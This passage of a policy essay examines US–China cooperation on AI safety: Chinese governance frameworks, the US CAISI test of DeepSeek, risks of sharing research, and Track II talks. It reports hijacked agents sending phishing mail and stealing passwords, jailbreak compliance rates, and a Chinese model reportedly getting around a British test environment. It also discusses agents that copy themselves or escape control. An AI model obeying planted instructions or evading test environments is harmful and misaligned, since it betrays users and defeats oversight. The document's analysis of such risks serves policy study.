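"Illegal information" means whatever Chinese law forbids, so the term could cover both bomb-making instructions and an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings. According to a column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the framework also lists threats to the state's "ideological security", and an appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. The framework covers both the fear that AI will escape human control and the fear that it will escape the order of state and society, although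 the columnist attributes the first to Americans and the second to China.

The double meaning causes trouble in diplomacy. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel warns that such a phrase may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. In September a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). An American could read security and safety as two separate promises, but TC260 uses anquan for both.

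### What the rules require and what officials check

China's first binding rules on AI, which covered recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, were meant to control information. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the government's immediate priority as "content security", or keeping AI from undermining the information environment that the Communist Party manages. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to evaluate their services for anquan, and those evaluations deal mainly with politically sensitive content. The final text was milder than the draft and gave equal weight to development, because the party wanted economic growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns.

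In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished these rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The Chinese government can evidently delay a product when it cares enough about the danger.

Its guidance on losing control of AI is newer and mostly softer. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) said that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and introduced grades of risk, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. The 2026 version pays more attention to agents and robots.

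Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that did not rush into further binding law after 2023 and kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

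AI agents may be the exception. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard.

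It is less clear how much anyone checks. Li Yangchun, who works at a state institute for internet research, described a system on Chinese state television in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data center, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed, as were tests for poisoned training data and for back doors in open-source components (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Wang may have wanted a bigger budget, but he was admitting that an important part of Li's system did not yet work.

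The written rules cover both political content and AI agents that escape human control, but the clearest evidence of enforcement is for the rules on content. Foreign testers have found the kind of behavior the framework warns about. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### An institute without a laboratory

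China has no state institute that tests frontier models as the British and American ones do. It presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, as their counterpart. Four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for CnAISDA, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

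The people behind the association have more influence than the association itself. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association's launch, although its website does not list her. All three have worked on AI risks for years and can reach senior officials.

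CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, government-backed research centers and groups under the industry ministry. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had wanted to become China's safety institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. It also gave China a representative in international talks without imposing new tests on Chinese companies. Fu said the government had supported its creation, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had backed it. A foreign institute can compare methods with CnAISDA but should not expect it to make a Chinese developer hand over a model.

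Even the name depends on the audience. In English "safety" comes before "development", and in Chinese the order is reversed.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. These were China's version of the Seoul summit commitments, in which developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger precautions. Signing shows that a company accepts the commitments in principle, but outsiders would need test results to know whether it keeps them.

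### The American test of DeepSeek

The US government published such results for DeepSeek in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, ran the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent doing an ordinary job, such as sorting a user's email, comes across a hidden instruction to do something harmful and obeys it. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked,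 because 12 times a very small rate can still be small.

The results for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, are easier to interpret. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Researchers outside government had already found the weakness. When a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on the original R1, the model blocked none of them, according to Fortune (2025).

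CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The report's presentation invited suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). Winsome Marketing, a marketing company, complained on its blog that the report did not explain which narratives it tested or how it judged them. The account of 190 questions addresses part of that complaint. Still, someone has to decide which political answers are misleading, and outsiders can check that judgment less easily than they can check whether an agent sent a phishing email.

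A more technical problem is that CAISI seems to have tested the DeepSeek and American models differently. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran model weights (the files that make up a trained model) on its own computers instead of using the developers' online services. It can't have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those models' weights. If the American services had extra filters and the DeepSeek files had none, the comparison favored the American models. The result still applies to anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model, because they get the same files.

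DeepSeek's poor result also does not apply to every Chinese model. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. CAISI judged the model probably more robust than other models with downloadable weights.

CAISI graded hijacked agents and political answers in the same report on national security risks, which is roughly what TC260 does under the name of anquan. An important difference is that CAISI has no power to censor anyone. But a Chinese official could reasonably point out that both governments worry about what AI models tell people.

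### Whether cooperation would aid repression

Some Americans may accept that accidents threaten both countries and still object to helping a government that censors and watches its own people. Kimmel lists "models aligned with authoritarian values" among critics' complaints about Beijing. The first moral objection is that cooperation could lend legitimacy to China's rules. If American officials signed a statement praising China's "AI safety" rules, Chinese officials could quote it whenever a foreigner criticized their censorship. A third country might also copy the whole set of rules and claim that the United States and China had both approved it.

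A narrow agreement would avoid most of this. Two governments can promise to warn each other about escaped AI agents without addressing each other's laws, and a technical memo gives Beijing far less prestige than a presidential visit. American presidents negotiated nuclear limits with Moscow while continuing to criticize its treatment of dissidents. The larger danger is that American officials might stop mentioning political prisoners to protect the AI dialogue, since China has suspended talks over unrelated grievances before. Washington could keep raising the issue, but it would have to accept some risk to the dialogue.

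Critics can also object that safety research produces tools for repression. A program that searches the messages of many AI agents for signs of a plot could probably be adapted to search people's messages. A filter that detects requests for malware works much like one that detects requests for banned books.

However, China had a working system of censorship long before anyone proposed an AI dialogue, and its companies have had to screen chatbots for political content since 2023, so most shared safety work would add little to what they can already do. American help with refusals might be an exception and add quite a lot, because DeepSeek's jailbreak results suggest that the company was bad at making its models' refusals withstand jailbreaks.

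The most serious objection is that safe AI could help a regime stay in power, because reliably obedient agents would carry out orders that some police officers might refuse. Framework 3.0 lists models that refuse users' instructions among its dangers. Research that makes AI obey its operators reduces the chance of dangerous refusals, such as refusing to shut down, but also of refusals that protect people, such as refusing a police officer's order to list everyone who attended an unregistered church.

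The reply to the fear of aiding repression is that Beijing has every reason to develop obedient AI by itself, so American help would at most bring it sooner. If Beijing used powerful systems it could not control, people everywhere would be in danger, including the Chinese citizens the objection is meant to protect. This is a good answer for research that Chinese laboratories would soon complete anyway, but a weaker one where American help would save them many years, because a regime can do a great deal to entrench itself in that time.

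Kimmel thinks the critics' points are fair but don't make cooperation hopeless. He expects that the two governments will never agree on censorship, and wants Washington to develop countermeasures and spread American AI abroad while working with China on risks that affect both countries. This approach addresses the influence of Chinese models in other countries but does less for people inside China, who would be subject to any tool that cooperation improved.

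### Weighing two lasting dangers

People can accept all of these points and still disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than an AI system that nobody controls. An uncontrolled system might kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Dictatorships have always ended, but one policed by AI that never tires or changes sides might not. Some people would consider endless repression worse than extinction.

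No one has a reliable estimate of how likely either outcome is. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has said there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to ETV Bharat. That is one expert's judgment, and a figure for permanent dictatorship would be at least as speculative.

A government doesn't always have to decide whether an uncontrolled AI system or lasting authoritarian rule would be worse. Suppose a joint project would lower the chance of an uncontrolled system by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 0.5 points. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support the project, but someone who thinks authoritarian rule is five times as bad should oppose it, because five times 0.5 is 2.5, which is more than 2. If the project raised the chance of authoritarian rule by only 0.1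 points, both should support it, as should anyone who thinks authoritarian rule is less than 20 times as bad.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the moral disagreement matters. A message that an AI agent has escaped is almost useless to a censor, so people with very different fears can support a channel for reporting such incidents. They will disagree about research on making models obey or refuse, because the same method could both prevent a catastrophe and strengthen a police state.

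### A method that makes models refuse

Imagine that an American laboratory finds a training method that makes refusals almost impossible to get around. The developer writes a list of forbidden requests, trains the model to refuse them, has testers try every trick they know, and then trains the model against the tricks that worked. Should the United States give this method to Chinese developers? (Whether it would also make their models more capable is a separate question.)

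The benefit could be large. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 percent between January and the autumn of 2025. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent could run one of these models in any country. If the method cut compliance with malicious requests from 94 percent to 8 percent, it would protect people in the United States as well as in China.

But a developer could replace nerve agents on the list with the Tiananmen killings and train the model in the same way. A student who can now get a forbidden answer with a clever question would then get a refusal. This worry is realistic because Singer and colleagues found that some of CnAISDA's members already test models both for answers that damage China's image and for advice on dangerous chemicals. Those members would have little reason to use a better method for only one of these purposes. A foreign government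 could hardly tell from outside what a company had trained its model to refuse.

Limiting the method to certain products would not solve the problem. A company can filter answers on its own website regardless of what the model says, so better refusals there would change little for either the student or the poisoner. Better refusals would matter more in downloaded models, which people can run without those filters, but they would do more damage to free speech as well as protect more against weapons. Both effects might be temporary, since TC260 notes that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models.

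A model that refuses more requests isn't always safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

A better approach would be to share findings but withhold the general method. American testers could tell a Chinese developer that its model gave usable help with a particular pathogen, describe the kind of trick that worked, and retest the model after a repair. They could also supply a finished filter that recognizes instructions for growing that pathogen. That filter couldn't be used to censor political essays, though the method for training filters could be applied to any subject. The developer might still invent a general method while repairing its model, but the United States would not have provided it. If the American laboratory had already published its method, withholding it from the talks would achieve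 nothing.

An agreement could also separate the uses by naming the harms it covers, such as mass-casualty weapons, unauthorized break-ins and agents that escape human control, and leaving out "illegal information". CnAISDA's launch document shows why the wording matters. It calls for early warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe, which an American official could readily accept. But it also calls on countries to combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", and Beijing would decide for itself what counts as either.

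Excluding certain partners is harder. The United States could refuse to work with police forces, state security agencies, propaganda departments and companies that sell surveillance systems. This would work for equipment or an online service, because the supplier can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. It would do much less to contain an idea, since a professor at Tsinghua who learned a useful technique could not easily keep it from the police. The Cyberspace Administration is the most awkward case because it enforces the rules on political content and also oversees China's guidance on losing control of AI. A ban on contact with censors would therefore shut out the regulator most likely to act on a warning. American officials could discuss incidents and test results with it without giving it any tools.

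## Which safety problems rivals can work on together

American testers can tell a Chinese developer that its model gave dangerous advice without explaining how to train a better one. In many other safety projects, it is harder to cooperate without sharing that kind of knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks to a government of working with a rival on four kinds of project, and concludes that two are safer to share than the others.

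### What cooperation could leak, speed up or enable

They ask four questions about a project:

- Could it speed up frontier AI everywhere?
- Could it help the rival close the gap or pull ahead?
- Could it leak secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weapons or power grids?
- Could it enable sabotage or misuse, for example through a back door in shared software?

Assessing a project's effect on speed takes two questions, because the project can advance both countries equally or mainly help one of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how safety research can speed up AI in general. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This improves the model's performance as well as its behavior.

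| Area | Speeds up the frontier | Helps the rival | Leaks secrets | Enables harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

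Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident and a list of who must be told about one. They are the safest area for cooperation because the people drafting them mostly write down what both sides already know. Two countries could agree on a standard for protecting model weights from theft while keeping their own security measures secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies try to get standards that favor themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say that some Chinese companies have done this through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but consider it an exception.

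Verification research also does little to advance AI, because a method for checking how much computing power a developer used doesn't improve the model. But an inspector in a data center might learn how its security works, and a country that helped build a checking device could secretly build in a way to cheat it. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make such cheating harder.

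Evaluations test what a model can do or is inclined to do. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid may require knowledge that a government keeps secret. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these methods can be useful outside testing. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later added the phrase to their models' standing instructions. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

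Infrastructure gets the worst ratings, but the risks vary widely within the category. Britain and Singapore have already published software for running evaluations, so another country can use it without learning any secrets. A shared supercomputer is riskier because someone could use it to train a harmful model as easily as to study a safe one.

All these ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, some of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes talks between Chinese and Western scientists. The researchers did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a protocol they rated safe to negotiate might not prevent any accidents. They also left out research on making models obey or refuse, where safety is hardest to separate from capability and repression.

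Scientists already collaborate without waiting for governments to settle these questions. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in the field and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Researchers evidently find the work worthwhile, but that does not mean it is harmless. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

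### Locks for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. A lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have started a war that killed millions of them.

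Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why the United States was able to share the designs. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. They could hardly have done so if the lock had been an inseparable part of the warhead's design.

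The locks would do well on all four questions. They did not make a weapon more powerful or help the Soviet Union catch up, gave away little that was secret, and gave Soviet engineers no access to American weapons. The United States also didn't need a Soviet promise, since it benefited even if it got nothing in return.

Some AI safeguards might be as easy to separate from the systems they control. An American company could describe a control that requires a person's approval before an agent can copy itself to a new server, without revealing how it trained the agent. A training method that makes the agent less likely to try to copy itself would be harder to share, because it might reveal much of how the company builds its models. The precedent therefore supports sharing simple external controls more than it supports joint research on training.

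The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required more access, because scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They needed to learn how large the explosion was, but not how the bomb worked. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control agreements, but it came about 25 years after the Americans had shared the locks. Washington and Beijing may not have that long, so it would be useful to know which subjects they already view similarly.

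### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and picked out 430 passages. They labeled each passage by the risk it described, the remedy it proposed, or both.

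Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed their differences until they agreed on a grade. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the passages showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant mostly different views. The researchers did not calculate how often the two graders agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how much the grades depend on who gave them.

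| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; tests that imitate an attacker |
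| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on subjects that few people in either government would object to, such as making AI reliable and consulting experts. It is weaker on dangerous capabilities, which matter more for preventing a catastrophe. For instance, American companies worried about AI that is very good at persuading people, but the Chinese documents hardly mentioned it. The reasons for outside audits also differed. Americans wanted an independent check on companies, whereas the Chinese documents treated outside auditors as an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves.

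Similar wording can also hide a conflict. Both countries' documents call for protecting model weights from theft, but each government might consider the other the most likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues propose avoiding this conflict by holding talks about criminals and other non-state actors, whom both governments would want to stop.

The American evidence is also out of date. Much of it came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded after the researchers finished their analysis. The researchers expect some continuity between administrations, but the study can't show what American officials want now. It also can't show whether officials in either country enforce what they wrote, or would be willing to discuss it with a rival.

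Siddiqui and colleagues did not base their recommendations on overlap alone. In the policy version of their study, they propose that official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. Discussions of technical standards would cover reliability and attack testing, and Track II talks would explore newer ideas. Evaluations carry more risk than protocols, but governments are better placed than professors to decide which secrets they can share.

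### What former officials thought feasible

Kimmel used some of the topics from that study in his 2026 poll, so the poll is not an entirely separate source of ideas. Seven former American officials and six safety or Track II experts rated each of his twelve topics from 1 to 5, separately for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

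Four topics led when he considered feasibility and value together:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- Biosecurity controls on AI models
- Risks from non-state actors
- Nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the topics on weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors did well because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. But of the four, the former officials gave only nuclear risk a better than even chance of progress. A topic can be worth discussing even when progress is unlikely, if success would prevent enough harm.

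The other topic they thought feasible was using new models to fix open-source software. An American bank and a Chinese hospital may run the same code, so a repair that either country publishes protects both. But whoever finds a flaw can exploit it until others install the repair, so a government that hears about a flaw early could use it for spying. Kimmel says that progress would require close cooperation, though the governments could begin with a statement of principles.

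The sample came from Kimmel's own contacts and is very small. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, perhaps enough to change the order of the topics. The safety group's greater optimism may reflect better knowledge of the technology or less experience of failed talks with China.

### What unofficial talks have produced

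Track II talks can try out topics that officials consider too risky or premature. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part in one, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they let people explore possible policies while governments keep "total deniability". Participants can also spend a hundred hours in discussion or produce a 50-page study, which officials rarely have time for. But governments can easily ignore the results.

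The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced the best-known statements. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin began the series in October 2023, and participants have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the first meeting, near Oxford, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

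After the Beijing meeting set red lines, the scientists in Venice considered how to keep developers from crossing them. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, and that countries could make market access depend on compliance. The Shanghai meeting in 2025 again called for red lines, and also for research on systems that are safe by design (AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*).

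The London meeting in April 2026 was about more immediate dangers. In the statement published in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists warned that within a year, non-state actors with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to put these in a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. No government has adopted the statement, but it covers similar subjects to those that Bessent said the two sides discussed before the September summit. Mythos could explain this overlap just as well as the statement's influence could, since it alarmed scientists and officials at about the same time.

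The best example of an unofficial idea reaching official talks comes from a different series, on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. The participants lacked common definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American group, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in Lima.

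The timing fits, but Kahl had a stake in the talks' success. A year before Lima, experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that AI in nuclear command could be a key point of agreement. Other unofficial groups worked on the subject, including one that met in Thailand in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Brookings and Tsinghua talks probably helped show that both sides could accept the principle, but it is impossible to know whether the presidents would have agreed to it without the talks.

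The incident channel is a weaker case because Xi had already shown interest in an emergency line in 2023, before the experts made their proposals. The scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting in 2024, and a Tsinghua expert proposed communication about AI incidents and joint or parallel exercises in May 2026 (AI Safety in China). Unofficial talks may be more useful now for working out the missing details, such as which incidents count.

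### A shared test for biological misuse

Biological misuse is a good worked example because it did well in Kimmel's poll and the London scientists made it a priority. If Washington and Beijing wanted a common test of whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, they would first have to agree on what to measure.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that Biden's order treated this as a question of how much an AI system adds to what someone could do with the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested for advice on hazardous chemicals, but put it in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. These approaches can give opposite results. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens that refuses to discuss them might pass a test for forbidden content and still be dangerous if users can download it and remove the refusals.

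The governments could measure the added help with an experiment. One hundred volunteers with no laboratory training would try to write a workable plan for growing a harmless virus, half using only the internet and half using the model as well. If 5 people succeeded in the internet group and 15 in the model group, the success rate would have risen from 10 to 30 percent. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true increase could be from 5 to 35 points. The governments would therefore need to agree on the number of volunteers as well as on how large an increase is too much.

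A shared set of questions and answers about a real pathogen would show which steps amateurs fail at and how experts get past them. It could also reveal what each government's weapons specialists know. Questions about a harmless virus would reduce this risk but measure the danger less exactly. Each country could also write its own questions to a common specification and keep them secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure computing environments that would let testers use private questions on a model without exposing them. But Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a subject for research, so governments shouldn't rely on it yet.

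Sharing the details of a biological safety test could help people build more capable or more dangerous models. A tester who found a better way to get biological answers from a model may also have found a way to make it better at chemistry or programming. Detailed scores could help someone build a dangerous model by showing whether each change had worked. Governments could limit both risks by telling each other only whether a model had passed. That would be less useful to a developer trying to fix a model, so a government might give its own companies the details and its rival only the result.

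If American testers examined an unreleased Chinese model directly, they could look for weaknesses to exploit later, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American one. Each country could avoid this by testing its own models. If a model failed a test when it was already available to download, the result would still need to be kept confidential, because a terrorist could use it to choose which model to download. Testing before release is therefore especially important for models that developers can't recall.

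The safest version of the project is a common protocol, under which each country writes secret questions, tests its own models before release and reports only whether they passed. That would move the project from evaluations, where Bucknall and colleagues see moderate risks, toward protocols, where they see minimal ones. It is also close to the London scientists' recommendation that the leading AI countries develop their own ability to test for biological misuse.

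Each government would still need a way to verify the other's results, but they could at least find out whether their tests measure the same thing. Each could run its own test on the same older, publicly downloadable model, and they could compare results without sharing the questions. If the American test found an increase of 20 points and the Chinese test found 2, at least one test would be flawed, and the governments could look for the fault before a more dangerous model arrived.

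## Proposals from parallel rules to a joint slowdown

Even if the United States and China agreed on a test for biological misuse, either could still release a model that had failed it. Proposals that go beyond a shared test range from each government regulating its own companies and telling the other what it has learned, to an agreement under which both stop their companies from training more capable models and may attack anyone who continues.

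### Rules that don't depend on the other side

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the modest version "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own developers safer, whatever the other did, because it believed its national security required this. The two would then exchange lessons, such as how to test whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator's control.

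Sheehan accepts that some of this would help a rival. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. He also thinks American officials could learn from how Chinese regulators run their system, which has made companies register and test their models for four years. He would not copy rules that conflict with American ideas about free speech or state power over companies.

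Neither government has to believe the other's promises. The Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a certain risk, but Sheehan thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. For example, an official who has run such a test can explain why the first version failed, which someone reading from a prepared statement probably can't do. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other has given up on safety to win.

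Neither side has promised anything, so there is little to defect from. If Beijing stopped testing, Americans would be more exposed to Chinese accidents but would keep their own rules. The approach is limited, however, because each government will take only the precautions that are worth taking alone. A month of testing might easily qualify, but a year without training new models might be worthwhile only if the other country stopped too, so neither would do it. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

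MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his framework and narrow the agenda to a few risks that experts can treat as technical problems: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They don't want the talks to aim at a treaty, or even at shared norms. Their model is the Lima promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each country would have kept humans in control anyway. Daniel Castro made a similar argument in China Daily in 2025. According to ITIF, a Washington think tank, he thinks the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and test models by attacking them without having similar laws.

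### Whether China should give up more

Chris McGuire wants the talks to lead to agreements that would constrain Chinese AI more than American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn an exchange of methods into an arms control negotiation. They also don't want safety talks used to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the purpose of export controls. For the same reason, they would not press China to stop publishing its models. Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its companies, and Washington encourages American developers to publish theirs.

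Unequal limits would require much more information than parallel rules, because American officials would have to know what Chinese laboratories were training. The United States would have less reason to worry about cheating, since it would have given up little and could quickly resume full speed if China cheated. China would give up more, so it would need a reason to sign. The obvious incentive is access to better chips, but McGuire wants to keep chips out of the safety talks. His proposal therefore offers China little in return, unless Beijing already wants the limits for its own safety.

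Paul Triolo's proposal goes further than exchanging methods but does not limit development. He thinks the governments could agree on "red lines" for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for now, but think red lines might follow once the two sides have built some trust. The incident channel fits their more modest plan, which allows for urgent messages between meetings.

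### A deal between the leaders

Others think presidents should negotiate. In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Brundage and Werner urged Trump to seek an "AI deal" with China. They saw an opportunity in his preference for deals based on shared interests rather than shared values, since a president who did not prioritize a liberal international order would have one less source of conflict with Beijing. Under their proposal, the two countries would agree on guardrails against catastrophe and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking computing power.

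Brundage and Werner also want the United States to reassure the Chinese Communist Party that it does not intend to use AI to destabilize the party's rule. They fear that if the party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or merge China's AI companies into one national champion. In the race model's terms, reassurance would reduce the follower's enmity. Democracies would increase that enmity if they used AI to weaken autocracies from within, as Amodei hopes they will.

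Such a reassurance seems hard to make believable. Beijing might think that an American app for getting around censorship broke the promise, while many Americans would see a ban on the app as abandoning Chinese dissidents. Brundage and Werner do not explain what either government should do if the other broke the deal.

Before the September summit, a liberal American think tank proposed smaller steps toward a slowdown. In Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz recommended five:

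- An emergency line for AI safety concerns
- A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require the two countries to slow down
- A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- A joint declaration that developers should publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- A statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control

The summit produced an agreement to set up the line and a timetable for more talks, but no published definition of a threat that would justify slowing down. Agreeing on one would be difficult. If a Chinese model matched the best American one at finding software flaws, officials in Washington might call that a security threat, and officials in Beijing might call it fair competition.

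The proposal to publish research would work better than the others if one country broke the agreement. If the United States published its methods for controlling AI and China kept its methods secret, Americans might still benefit, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into models that people download around the world. The United States shared its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union for much the same reason. But publication would also give Chinese censors any method that made models better at refusing requests.

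The Center for American Progress expects the Chinese government's repressiveness to give it a reason to cooperate. A party that crushes threats to its rule has cause to fear an AI system that spreads chaos across the country. It may worry most about American laboratories, because it believes it can control its own. This seems plausible, although the party could instead tighten control at home and agree to nothing abroad.

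### Preparing to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

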